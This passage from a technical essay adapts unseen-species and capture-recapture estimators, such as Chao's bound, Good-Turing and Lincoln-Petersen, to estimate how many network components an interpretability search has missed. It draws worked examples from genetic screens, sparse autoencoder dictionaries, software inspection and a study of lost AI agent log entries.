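The same average is therefore compatible with missing a twentieth of the genes or more than a third. The spread of the counts helps distinguish these cases, because a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. In the GPI screen, the counts for all 22 genes had a mean of 5.2 and a variance of about 15. A gamma distribution of rates with k = 2.8 reproduces that variance and predicts 1.2 missing genes, compared with 0.1 for equal rates. This calculation uses the two genes known to have a count of zero. A geneticist studying an unfamiliar pathway would not have that information and would have to infer both k and the number of missing genes from the found genes alone.

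A Bayesian analysis quantifies the resulting uncertainty. It weights every combination of k and the number of missing genes by its prior plausibility and by how well it explains the observed counts, then reports the range that holds most of the weight. Geneticists who did this for eight published screens found that variable rates fitted significantly better than a single rate, and that the ranges for the number of missing genes were much wider than earlier claims of saturation had implied. For one region of the fruit fly genome, an independent estimate from genomic data fell within the predicted range.

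Even this analysis depends on the assumed curve at rates near zero, where there are no data. If there were a hundred more genes, each with a one in ten thousand chance of showing up in the screen, the counts would almost certainly be the same as if those genes did not exist.

### Estimates from the rarest finds

Another family of estimators avoids choosing a curve and relies on the number of components found exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂. Components found once are informative about the missing ones because they were nearly missed themselves, while those found ten times provide little information.

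The simplest estimate is Good-Turing, which I. J. Good published from an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the chance that the next hit is on a new component as f₁/n, where n is the total number of hits so far. The formula comes from setting each hit aside in turn and checking whether its component appears among the other n − 1. The component is missing from them only if it was found exactly once, which is true for f₁ of the n hits.

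In the GPI screen, three genes had a single allele, so the estimated chance that the next mutation would be in a new gene was 3/115, or 2.6%. As a rough check, the two missing genes make up 4.0% of the total coding sequence, which would be the true chance if length alone determined mutation rates.

The share of genes missing was 9%, which is a different quantity from both figures. Genes that are hard to hit account for few of the future hits, even if there are many of them. For a network, the Good-Turing figure would equal the missing effect if a search found components in proportion to their contribution to the behavior. Few searches come close to that, because most never list components below some threshold.

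For the number missing, there is a lower bound due to the statistician Anne Chao. Suppose that component i has its own hit rate λᵢ, with no restriction on how the rates differ. The expected numbers of components found zero times, once and twice are then

f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ),  f₁ = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ),  f₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ² e^(−λᵢ)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two sums, so f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂. Rearranging gives

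f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

The two sides are equal when all the rates are equal. The more the rates differ, the further the true number tends to lie above the bound. The table compares this bound with Barrett's equal-rate estimate for the screens described above. The chromosome 4 row uses Hochman's 1973 data.

| Screen | Hits | Genes found | Found once | Found twice | Missing, equal rates | Missing, Chao's bound |
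|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic bacterium | 26 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GPI anchor, mouse cells | 115 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| X chromosome, fruit fly | 33 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Chromosome 4, fruit fly | 186 | 36 | 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 16.7 |

The two estimates agree for the bacterium, where the counts are fairly even. For the GPI anchor, Chao's estimate is close to the two genes known to be missing, while the equal-rate estimate is far too low. The bound of 12.5 for the X chromosome is unreliable because it depends on a single gene that happened to have two alleles. With two such genes, the bound would be 6.3. For this reason, Collins and colleagues declined to use a related method based on the genes with one and two alleles.

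The bound can also be much too low. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question fifteen times and the answers fall into six groups by meaning. Three groups contain one answer and two contain two, the same f₁ and f₂ as in the GPI screen, so Chao's bound is again 2.25. But 21 meanings are unseen, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any given answer, compared with 2 missing items in the GPI screen. The Good-Turing estimate was more accurate, putting the chance of a new meaning at 3/15, or 20%, when the true chance was 21%.

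This contrast is typical, because estimating how much more there is to find is harder than forecasting the results of a little more searching. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates the question of how much one could discover from the question of how much one will discover in a given amount of further work. For the second question there is an estimator by Good and Toulmin. If the extra work is r times the work already done, the expected number of new finds is

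f₁r − f₂r² + f₃r³ − f₄r⁴ + …

The estimator works for r up to about 1, which means at most doubling the effort. For larger r, the terms grow and the estimate becomes very unstable. Eriksson proves that for r up to about 1, no other estimator that respects the problem's natural symmetries has a better error rate than always predicting zero.

The two cell lines in the GPI screen can be used to test the formula. The first line gave 71 alleles in 18 genes, with four genes hit once, three hit twice and two hit three times. The second gave 44 more alleles, so r is 0.62. The formula predicts 1.9 new genes, and the second line added two. An auditor can do the same with any search by forecasting how many new components extra searches will find, then running them and comparing. A failed forecast shows that something is wrong with the assumptions before anyone relies on the estimate of the total, which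 is harder to make.

### A worked case with eight search runs

Suppose that an auditor runs a search for refusal components eight times, on a fresh sample of prompts each time. Together the runs find 40 components, 12 of them in only one run and 6 in exactly two. Each run either finds a component or doesn't, so the count for a component cannot exceed eight, and Chao's bound gains a factor of (t − 1)/t for t runs:

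missing ≥ (7/8) × 12² / (2 × 6) = 10.5

The total is then at least 50.5 components, and the fraction found is at most 40/50.5, or about 79%. Twelve components turned up in only one of the eight runs, so each run contributed an average of 12/8 = 1.5 components that no other run found. The auditor can expect a ninth run to add about as many new components, or slightly fewer.

The bound is sensitive to small changes in these counts. If two of the components found twice had turned up only once, f₁ would be 14 and f₂ would be 4, and the bound would rise to 21.4. If two of the components found once had each turned up in one more run, it would fall to 5.5. The ceiling on the fraction found would be 65% in the first case and 88% in the second, with the same list of 40 components. Vipulanandan and colleagues call this sensitivity fragility, and propose a correction that pulls the Good-Turing and Good-Toulmin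 estimates toward a neutral middle value when single finds dominate the sample. Across 360 experiments, the correction was about as accurate as the standard estimates in stable cases and more stable in small samples with many rare items. A simpler option for an auditor is to do more runs and report how far the result moves when a few counts change.

A search run also returns a set of components, which may not be independent of each other. Eriksson gives the extreme example of animals that all live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. No estimator can work in that case, so Eriksson assumes a limit on how many species one observation can reveal. In a network, thirty components might respond only to one rare type of prompt. Each run then finds all thirty or none, depending on whether it includes that type of prompt, so eight runs provide eight pieces of evidence about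 this group, not 240. Chao's inequality still holds on average, but the estimate from any one audit can be far from that average.

### What plays the part of a mutation in a network

Geneticists use random mutation when they can't conveniently disable every gene in turn, but researchers who study a network can often test every component. For example, an auditor can mean-ablate each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately, in 144 passes over a set of prompts. No head is then left unsampled, so a Poisson or Chao estimate would add no information. The search can still miss heads whose role single ablation on those prompts cannot show, such as a head whose work another head takes over, or one that acts only on other kinds of prompt. The same applies to the model's neurons, although testing them takes longer. Attribution patching also scores every component, so its errors come from the approximation,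 not from untested components.

Frequency estimates are useful when a search does not test everything, or when its results vary between runs for a relevant reason. Many searches are deterministic, so the same model, prompts and settings always produce the same list. Running such a search eight times finds every component on the list eight times, so f₁ is zero, and so is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new find. An auditor who took this at face value would report perfect saturation on the evidence of what is effectively a single run. Rahn-Lee and colleagues avoided the same mistake by not counting sister colonies as separate mutants.

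Changing the prompts is the most natural source of variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures how much difference this makes. It uses variants of attribution patching to find circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It measures agreement between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

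| What changed between runs | Mean Jaccard index | Shared connections, for two circuits of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same data set | 0.561 | 72% |
| New data set of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

The first row comes from bootstrap resampling, which builds each new data set by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. A large bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and includes others more than once. The resulting circuits were the least alike and reproduced the model's behavior worst. Agreement was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. An auditor who used bootstrap runs would probably see more single finds, and therefore estimate a larger missing number, than one who generated fresh prompts. Bootstrap runs also cannot reveal a component that none of the original prompts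 activates.

The lists diverge further when the method changes too. For one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit from one combination of settings had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. But runs with different settings are different searches, so their overlap requires a different kind of estimate.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests that researchers call a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. But a search that misses the same half of the mechanism every time would score 1.

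### Single finds near the threshold

Treating search runs as mutations has a deeper problem, which is that a component found in one run out of eight may just have scored well by chance. A gene that a screen hits once is as real as one it hits ten times, because researchers confirm each case. Rahn-Lee and colleagues, for example, put a working copy of the suspected gene back into each mutant and checked that the mutant's response to a magnet improved.

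*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Attribution patching added its own noise, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Suppose a search averages each connection's effect over 100 prompts and lists every connection above a threshold, and one connection's true effect is 10% below that threshold. With exact scores, the average has a standard error of 5% of the effect, and the connection passes by chance about 1% of the time. If the standard deviation is one and a half times the mean, as it might be with attribution patching, the standard error is 15% and the connection passes about 23% of the time. It would then have an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of eight runs, although it doesn't meet the definition.

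With exact scores, however, connections well above the threshold appear in every run and those well below it never do, so repeated runs differ only in the borderline cases. Applying Chao's estimate to the raw lists would mostly count further borderline connections that might occasionally pass the threshold, which is not what the auditor wants to know.

To remedy this, the auditor can confirm the finds before counting them, by ablating each listed component individually on a larger, separate set of prompts and dropping those that fall short of the smallest effect that counts. In the eight-run example, suppose six of the twelve components found only once fail this test and everything else passes. That leaves 34 components, with f₁ and f₂ both equal to 6. The bound falls from 10.5 missing components to 2.6, and the ceiling on the fraction found rises from 79% to 93%. The frequency estimate still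 saves a great deal of work, because confirmation takes 40 ablations here, whereas testing every feature in a dictionary of 131,000 would take 131,000.

Random ablation is a closer counterpart to mutation. It is unnecessary for single heads, which can be tested one at a time, but the number of combinations soon grows too large to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and almost half a million triples, and its neurons form 679 million pairs. An auditor can instead ablate a random group of heads, see whether the behavior fails, and if it does, narrow the group down to the heads responsible. A random group of 20 heads has a 1.8% chance of including any particular pair, so about 163 groups would include each pair three times on average. Testing every pair separately would take 10,296 runs.

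Unlike the geneticist, the auditor chooses the groups at random, so every pair has the same chance of inclusion and the Poisson figure of 5% for pairs never tested is close to correct. The chance of detecting a tested pair can still vary. Ablating 20 heads at once may break the behavior for other reasons, or remove an opposing head and so hide the damage. Smaller groups reduce this problem but need many more runs. With groups of five, the auditor would need about 3,100 runs to include each pair three times on average.

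## Estimating the missing from the overlap between searches

Frequency estimates suit repeated runs of one search. For two searches that work differently, such as attribution patching and ablating random groups, an auditor can instead use the number of components that both found. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they mark animals and catch them again.

### The estimate from two searches

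Suppose that search A finds 30 refusal features in a fixed dictionary, search B finds 25, and 20 features are on both lists. A therefore found 20 of B's 25, or 80%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the refusal features, A found about 80% of those too. Since 30 is 80% of 37.5, the total is about 37.5. Writing n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists, m for the number on both and N for the total gives

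m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The two lists together contain 35 different features, so about 2.5 are missing and the fraction found is 93%. The missing number also has a formula of its own:

missing = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both = (10 × 5) / 20 = 2.5

When m is small, the estimate tends to be too high, and when m is zero, it is infinite. Chapman's correction adds one to each count:

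N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here it gives 37.4, almost the same as before. But for lists of six and five features that share only one, the correction lowers the estimate from 30 to 20.

Chance also affects the overlap. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives a simple confidence interval for two lists, which in this example is 37.5 ± 4.2. The total can't be below the 35 features already found, so the range is 35 to about 42, which means zero to about seven are missing. This interval accounts only for chance. It is valid if the population is closed, the matching is exact, every component is equally likely to be found and the searches are independent. If those assumptions fail, the error can be far larger.

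### A closed population and exact matching

A population is closed if its members stay the same from one search to the next. A trained network's weights don't change between searches, but the searches must also use the same criterion for counting a component. If search A uses zero ablation and search B uses mean ablation, some features may qualify in only one of them. Those features can't be on both lists, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

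Failed matches have the same effect. If A and B used separate dictionaries and a matching rule failed to pair 4 of the 20 shared features, the overlap would fall to 16. The auditor would then count 39 different features instead of 35, and the estimated number missing would rise from 2.5 to 7.9.

False finds also inflate the estimated total. Volunteers trying to shorten a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed to know which lemmas and definitions the rest of the proof used. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) compared a simple text search for uses in other files with a complete index built from the compiled proof. Only 81.8% of the uses that the text search reported were real, so the capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true total. When one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the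 true total divided by the other list's precision, which here is 0.818.

If the five features that only B found in the refusal example were all false, the total would be 30 and nothing would be missing. The auditor should therefore confirm the finds first, as with repeated runs.

### Unequal catchability

The estimate also goes wrong if the same components are easy for both searches. Let pᵢ be the chance that A finds component i and qᵢ the chance that B does. If the searches are otherwise independent, the expected overlap is N times the average of pᵢqᵢ, and the estimate is close to

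N × (average p × average q) / (average p × average q + covariance of p and q)

The estimate is accurate if either search finds all components equally often, even if the other does not. When p and q rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the estimate is too low.

Suppose a model has 40 components, of which 20 are easy (each search has a 90% chance of finding any one of them) and 20 are hard (a 10% chance). On average, each search finds 20 components, and 16.4 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 24.4, which implies that the two searches together missed less than one component. They actually missed 16.4, nearly all of them hard.

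Catchability in networks is probably this uneven, because components with large effects are easy for almost any search to find and those just above the threshold are hard for all of them. Dictionary training shows a similar pattern. Across the 96 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequently active features were those shared by all nine of their dictionaries, although some features found in only one dictionary were also very active.

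One remedy is to group components that are about equally easy to find and estimate each group's total separately. In the proof, the text search found 97.3% of uses within the same file but 16.1% of uses in other files, so Takamatsu and colleagues recommend treating the two kinds separately. An auditor could group components by layer or by how often they are active. In the example of 40 components, separate estimates would give the right total of 20 for each group. But the expected overlap among the hard-to-find components is only 0.2, so in most audits the searches would have no hard component in common, and the estimate would be useless for the group that matters most.

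### Searches with the same blind spots

Even if all components were equally prominent, two searches that work in the same way could miss the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives an example with TopK dictionaries that keep 16 or 32 features at each token position. In 74% to 89% of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's dictionary kept. A standard attribution graph predicts the effect from gradients while treating the set of kept features as fixed, so it misses every feature that zeroing adds to the set.

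A common refinement recomputes the attention weights exactly. When it kept the original selection, it hardly helped, lowering the typical error in one model from 0.774 to 0.769, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The two methods' lists would overlap heavily and omit the same features, so an auditor relying on that overlap would conclude that little was missing.

If the searches tend to find different components, the estimate is too high. For example, single ablation misses components joined by OR, while restoring activations misses those joined by AND. Suppose a circuit has ten components that only ablation can find, ten that only restoration can find and ten that both can. If each search finds everything it can, each lists 20, with 10 in common. The estimated total is then 40, although only 30 exist and the searches have found them all.

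Takamatsu and colleagues report a case from an earlier study of citations in mathematics textbooks. Authors cite a theorem by its label or its name, but seldom need both. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label also turned up in a search by name, and this low overlap made the lists look much less complete than they were.

### How dependence changes the answer

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, express dependence between two lists as an odds ratio. For component searches, this is the odds that B finds a component that A found, divided by the odds that B finds one that A missed. Independent searches have an odds ratio of 1. Rearranging the definition gives

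missing = odds ratio × (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

In the refusal example, the missing number is 2.5 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Missing | Total | Fraction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 36.25 | 97% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 93% |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 88% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 74% |
| 10 | 25 | 60 | 58% |

Every row is consistent with the same two lists. At an odds ratio of 10, B finds two thirds of the features that A found and one sixth of those that A missed, a less extreme difference than the ratio may suggest. In the earlier example of 20 easy and 20 hard components, the odds ratio is about 21, even though neither search influences the other.

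Sun and colleagues propose that researchers who cannot defend independence should assume only a range for the odds ratio. If an auditor assumes a ratio between 0.5 and 10, the total lies between about 36 and 60, and Sun and colleagues' methods widen that range to allow for chance. The width of the final interval depends on a judgment about the searches that the auditor cannot check from the two lists.

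An auditor can also work backward from the claim that the searches found at least 80% of the features. For that to be true, they must have missed no more than 8.75 features, which requires an odds ratio of 3.5 or less. Readers can then ask whether two searches of this kind could be more dependent than that.

### Three or more searches

A third search provides some evidence about dependence. Suppose that a search C also finds 25 features, two of them new.

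| Found by | Features |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 16 |
| A and B only | 4 |
| A and C only | 5 |
| B and C only | 2 |
| A only | 5 |
| B only | 3 |
| C only | 2 |
| None | unknown |

The usual tool is a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of the expected count in each row as a sum:

log(count) = u + aA + bB + cC + dAB + eAC + fBC + gABC

Here A is 1 in rows for features that search A found and 0 in the others, and B and C are defined the same way. a, b and c reflect how much each search finds. d, e and f describe the dependence between pairs of searches, and g describes how the dependence between two searches changes with the third. In the last row A, B and C are all zero, so u is the logarithm of the number of missing features.

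The model has eight unknowns, but the auditor has only seven counts. The convention is to set g, the highest interaction, to zero. The odds ratio between A and B must then be the same among features that C missed as among those that C found. Among the features C found, it is (16 × 2)/(5 × 2) = 3.2. For it to be 3.2 among the rest as well, the last row must contain 12 features:

missing = (16 × 5 × 3 × 2) / (4 × 5 × 2) = 12

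If the auditor assumes instead that A and B are independent when C is ignored, the estimated total is still 37.5. The three searches have found 37 features, so an estimated 0.5 are missing. Both assumptions fit the seven counts exactly.

With g fixed at zero, the counts can help test the pairwise terms, because a model that omits one of them may fit badly. They can't test g, because any value of g fits perfectly with a suitable value of u. If the odds ratio between A and B is twice as high among features that C found as among those it missed, 6 features are missing, and if it is half as high, 24 are. Adding searches doesn't solve this, since four searches provide 15 counts for 16 unknowns.

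Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show how much this choice can matter. They used four lists that together document 4,400 civilian casualties of the 1999 Kosovo war. Setting the highest interaction to zero gave an estimated total of 16,941. Assuming only that the Human Rights Watch and American Bar Association lists were independent gave 9,691. They preferred the second assumption because the two organizations had interviewed refugees in similar regions without trying to include or avoid each other's witnesses. But an odds ratio of about 2 between those lists would raise the lower estimate to the higher one.

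They conclude that researchers who can't justify an assumption from knowledge of the lists should not publish an estimate. That standard is hard to meet with four component searches, because the highest interaction is then a ratio of ratios of odds ratios, and few auditors would have any basis for judging its size. People can at least debate a statement about two particular searches, such as attribution patching and random-group ablation.

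### Why there is no upper limit

Unequal catchability causes a similar problem when an auditor repeats one search many times. *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments* (Huggins, 2001) concluded that population size cannot be identified in this case without further conditions. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes, so even a very large sample may not distinguish between them.

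*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example in which researchers make six attempts to catch animals and catch 100 different ones. If the animals' chances of being caught on each attempt are spread evenly between 0.0085 and 0.76, about 22 animals are missing. If the animals instead fall into three groups with chances of 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69, about 15 are missing. The two cases predict exactly the same proportions of animals caught once, twice and so on. In both cases, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught over the six attempts, so the difference doesn't come from animals that are impossible to catch.

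In another example, there are five attempts and catchability follows one of two standard smooth curves. The proportions the two curves predict differ by at most about 0.001, but one curve implies 83 missing animals and the other 156. Chao's lower bound for these data is about 25, which is consistent with both.

Other statisticians have qualified Link's result but have not removed the difficulty. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, give a criterion for when a chosen family of catchability curves determines the population size. Link had already accepted that a family could do this, but objected that researchers seldom have grounds for choosing one family over another. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, show that the size is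 identifiable if the analysis uses the full likelihood, which includes the probability of the number of animals caught, but the resulting estimate of the share missed converges to a lower bound.

Another approach divides the components into classes, such as easy and hard, and estimates how likely a search is to find a component in each class. *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, 2020) proves that such a model determines the total only if there are at least twice as many searches as classes. Separating easy from hard components therefore takes at least four searches. The paper also reports a published application that used ten classes with three lists, the equivalent of three searches.

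*Estimating the number of classes* (2007) proves that, without assuming how catchability is distributed, confidence intervals for the total must be one-sided, with a lower limit but no useful upper limit. The dictionary in the refusal example could contain another 1,000 refusal features that the searches almost never find, like genes that a screen almost never hits, and the lists would look the same.

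Unlike a forest, a network has a fixed number of components, which limits how many a search could have missed. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so at most 144 can drive a behavior. For a dictionary of 131,000 features, the ceiling is 131,000, which is too high to help an auditor who has found 35.

### Results from software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects a review has missed, treating each inspector's list of defects as one search. As Takamatsu and colleagues recount, Eick and colleagues introduced this use of the method in 1992 and applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs. Nobody knew how many defects those documents contained, so the reviews could not show whether the estimates were accurate.

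Briand and colleagues later ran two experiments with documents whose defects they knew. They put back 15 to 29 defects that people had made while writing each document or had discovered later in development, and gave the documents to 12 professionals in one experiment and 13 in the other. They could then compare the estimates with the true number of defects, though each document had only a small number.

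In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) writes that dependence between inspectors has been the method's main weakness in this field. Theodoro also describes a recent project that used several language models as judges to count errors in labeled data. The project's intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count of the errors found.

### A test on AI agents' logs

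Theodoro's own study, published in November 2026, tests capture-recapture on a larger population with a known total. The population consists of actions by AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, for example by editing a customer's record. Logs of these actions can lose entries, and Theodoro wanted to estimate how many actions appeared in none of the logs. A separate ledger recorded the true number, which was not used in the estimate.

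In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions in each run. Two logs recorded the actions as they happened, one on the agent's side and one on the receiving side. Partway through, Theodoro shut down the relays that carried both logs, cutting them off, then restarted the relays 15 to 45 seconds later. A third record came from the final state of the environment, which shows what the actions changed unless a later action undid it. On average, 6.8% of actions were missing from all three records.

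Theodoro had chosen the Lincoln-Petersen estimator in advance, with the two logs combined as one list and the final state as the other. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically within four actions of the true number. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults that coincided with the laptop sleeping or running low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the interval contained the true number in 90% of runs, but 20 of them had left full records, and it contained the true number in 19 of those.

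The result depended on the choice of lists. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true value in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. One outage had hit both logs, so they were missing many of the same actions. The final state missed actions for an unrelated reason. It showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so it was nearly independent of the logs. The odds ratio that would have made the estimate exactly right had a median of 1.04, and in half of the runs it was between 0.83 and 1.29.

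Theodoro also tried an interval that assumed only a range for the odds ratio. With a range of 1 to 1.5, it contained the true value in 271 runs and was about 40 actions wide, while the original interval was 33 wide. Theodoro picked that range after seeing the results, so this result is weaker evidence than the main test.

In four other studies, Theodoro took complete records of agent sessions and simulated deleting entries from them. Each row of the table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true value with and without a particular fault.

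| Fault | With the fault | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries by what the action did, customer-service tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Matching entries by what the action did, infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| A batch tool whose individual actions no log listed | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| 20% more loss for actions that the final state could not show | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

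These failures were not visible in the output. When loss depended moderately on the action, the interval was barely wider than usual, so the estimate looked as precise as a correct one. Stronger dependence was less misleading because it made the interval noticeably wider. With 80% more loss for the hidden actions, the interval contained the truth 90.7% of the time, but its average width grew from 39 actions to about 1,900.

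### The six conditions for component searches

Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on the estimate. An engineer can't tell from the estimate whether a condition has failed, and so has to check the conditions by reviewing how the logs work. Each condition has a counterpart for component searches.

| Condition for logs | Counterpart for component searches |
|---|---|
| No counter of all actions is available | Testing every component is too expensive; otherwise the auditor should do that |
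| Entries match exactly | The components have fixed identities, as heads, neurons and the features of a single dictionary do |
| At least two logs list every kind of action individually, and neither loses a batch as a unit | At least two searches cover every layer and type of component, list components individually and do not discard whole blocks |
| One record is of a different kind | One search works on a different principle, such as random-group ablation alongside attribution patching |
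| Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as the others | Components that the gradient searches miss are as easy for the other search to find as the rest |
| The interval allows for loss in blocks | The interval allows for components that the searches find or miss in groups, for instance because they respond to the same type of prompt |

An auditor can meet most of these conditions by design. Using one dictionary solves the matching problem, and the auditor can choose the scope of each search. To allow for groups, Theodoro measured how much the results varied between sessions and widened the interval accordingly. In the simulation with blocks of 12, this raised coverage from about 56% to 95%. An auditor could do the same with prompt types or layers in place of sessions.

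The fifth condition is the hardest to justify. Theodoro knew that entries went missing from the logs because of relay failures, which have nothing to do with whether a later action undoes an earlier one. Researchers rarely have a comparable explanation for the components a search misses. A feature with a weak effect is hard to find with either gradients or ablation, so changing the method doesn't make the searches independent. Both methods may also miss a feature if another component compensates for it. Widening the interval doesn't solve this. When Theodoro gave all three records of a session the same randomly chosen rate of loss, the wider interval contained the true value in only 49.5% of cases in one environment and 17.4% in the other.

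### Why the overlap of dictionaries is not a count of features

It is tempting to apply Lincoln-Petersen to sparse autoencoders, treating two dictionaries as two searches for the model's features. If both have n features and a share s of them match, the estimate simplifies to

N = n × n / (s × n) = n / s

Li's attribution-graph study includes the numbers for such a calculation. Li trained dictionaries of two sizes on the same layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and counted features as matching if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. With 16,384 features, 19.8% matched between seeds, which suggests that the layer has about 83,000 features. With 2,048 features, 30.7% matched, which suggests about 6,700. Both estimates are for the same layer, so at least one must be wrong by a large factor.

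Other studies show the same pattern. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained from different random seeds, at three dictionary sizes, for one embedding model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of only 15 features five times to check a classification of reasoning steps.

| Model | Dictionary size | Share matched | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
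| ORZ-7B, a reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% | 16 |
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% | 560 |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% | 4,700 |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% | 60,000 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 2,048 | 30.7% | 6,700 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 16,384 | 19.8% | 83,000 |

For the Gemini embeddings, the implied total rises more than a hundredfold as the dictionary grows. The first row's estimate of 16 features is clearly too low for the layer studied in a 7-billion-parameter model, because the dictionary had room for only 15. Its high overlap shows that training reliably finds the same 15 broad categories.

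The estimate also changes with training. In Li's larger dictionaries, the overlap between seeds rose as training continued, so the implied number of features fell although the model hadn't changed. Li trained the wide dictionaries on about twice as much data as the narrow ones, which should have reduced the gap between the estimates of 83,000 and 6,700. When Li trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on many passes over 12,288 activations, 0.0037% of features matched, which would imply more than 400 million features. Two dictionaries that started from the same weights but were trained on the data in different orders shared 30.0% of their features, which lowers the estimate from 83,000 to about 55,000.

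Dictionaries violate several of the assumptions. Feature splitting means the population isn't closed, and dictionaries that cover the same plane with different axes break the assumption of exact matching. Both effects inflate the estimated total, while unequal catchability lowers it. In the earlier example of a model with 20,000 features, two dictionaries of 10,000 shared the 9,000 most common. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be about 11,100, just over half the true number.

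Running different searches within a single dictionary, as in the example of 30, 25 and 20, avoids most of these problems. But the estimate then covers only that dictionary, and it still depends on the odds ratio between the searches.

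## Testing the components the search left out

The overlap between searches is only indirect evidence about components that no search found. An auditor can test those components directly by ablating a random sample of everything the search rejected or never tested, one component at a time. This requires no assumption about how two searches depend on each other. But the sample must be random, and ablating a component alone must show what it does, which isn't the case for backup components.

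### Random draws from the remainder

Suppose a share p of the remaining components meet the auditor's definition. The chance that n random draws include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n draws without a hit, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

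In a large model, even a tiny share of the remaining neurons can be a large number. Suppose a search has found 800 neurons and a million remain. After 3,000 clean draws, the share missed is below 0.1% of that million, but that could still be up to 1,000 neurons, so the search may have found only 44% of the mechanism's neurons. To claim that it found at least 90%, the auditor has to rule out more than 88 missed neurons, which takes about 34,000 clean draws.

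If the sample contains a hit, the auditor can still estimate how many neurons the search missed. One hit in 3,000 draws suggests about 333, with an upper limit of about 1,600. As with repeated searches, the auditor should confirm every hit on new prompts, because noise can push irrelevant neurons over the threshold. If that happens to one irrelevant neuron in a thousand, 34,000 draws will produce about 34 false hits.

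The testing takes a manageable amount of time on a moderately sized model. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched roughly 150 to 260 single neurons per second in Gemma-2-9B. At that speed, 34,000 ablations would take two to four minutes per prompt, or about four to six hours for 100 prompts. Testing all million neurons would take about thirty times as long.

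Their experiments also show why the sample has to be random. They could make 256 exact measurements per layer, which they used to correct attribution patching's estimates for the unmeasured neurons. When they measured only the neurons with the largest estimates and corrected the rest by the typical error among those, accuracy got worse in eight of nine settings. They then used some of the measurements on a random sample spread evenly across small and large estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check more of the largest estimates. An auditor who has verified the top of a list can't assume that the estimates further down are equally reliable.

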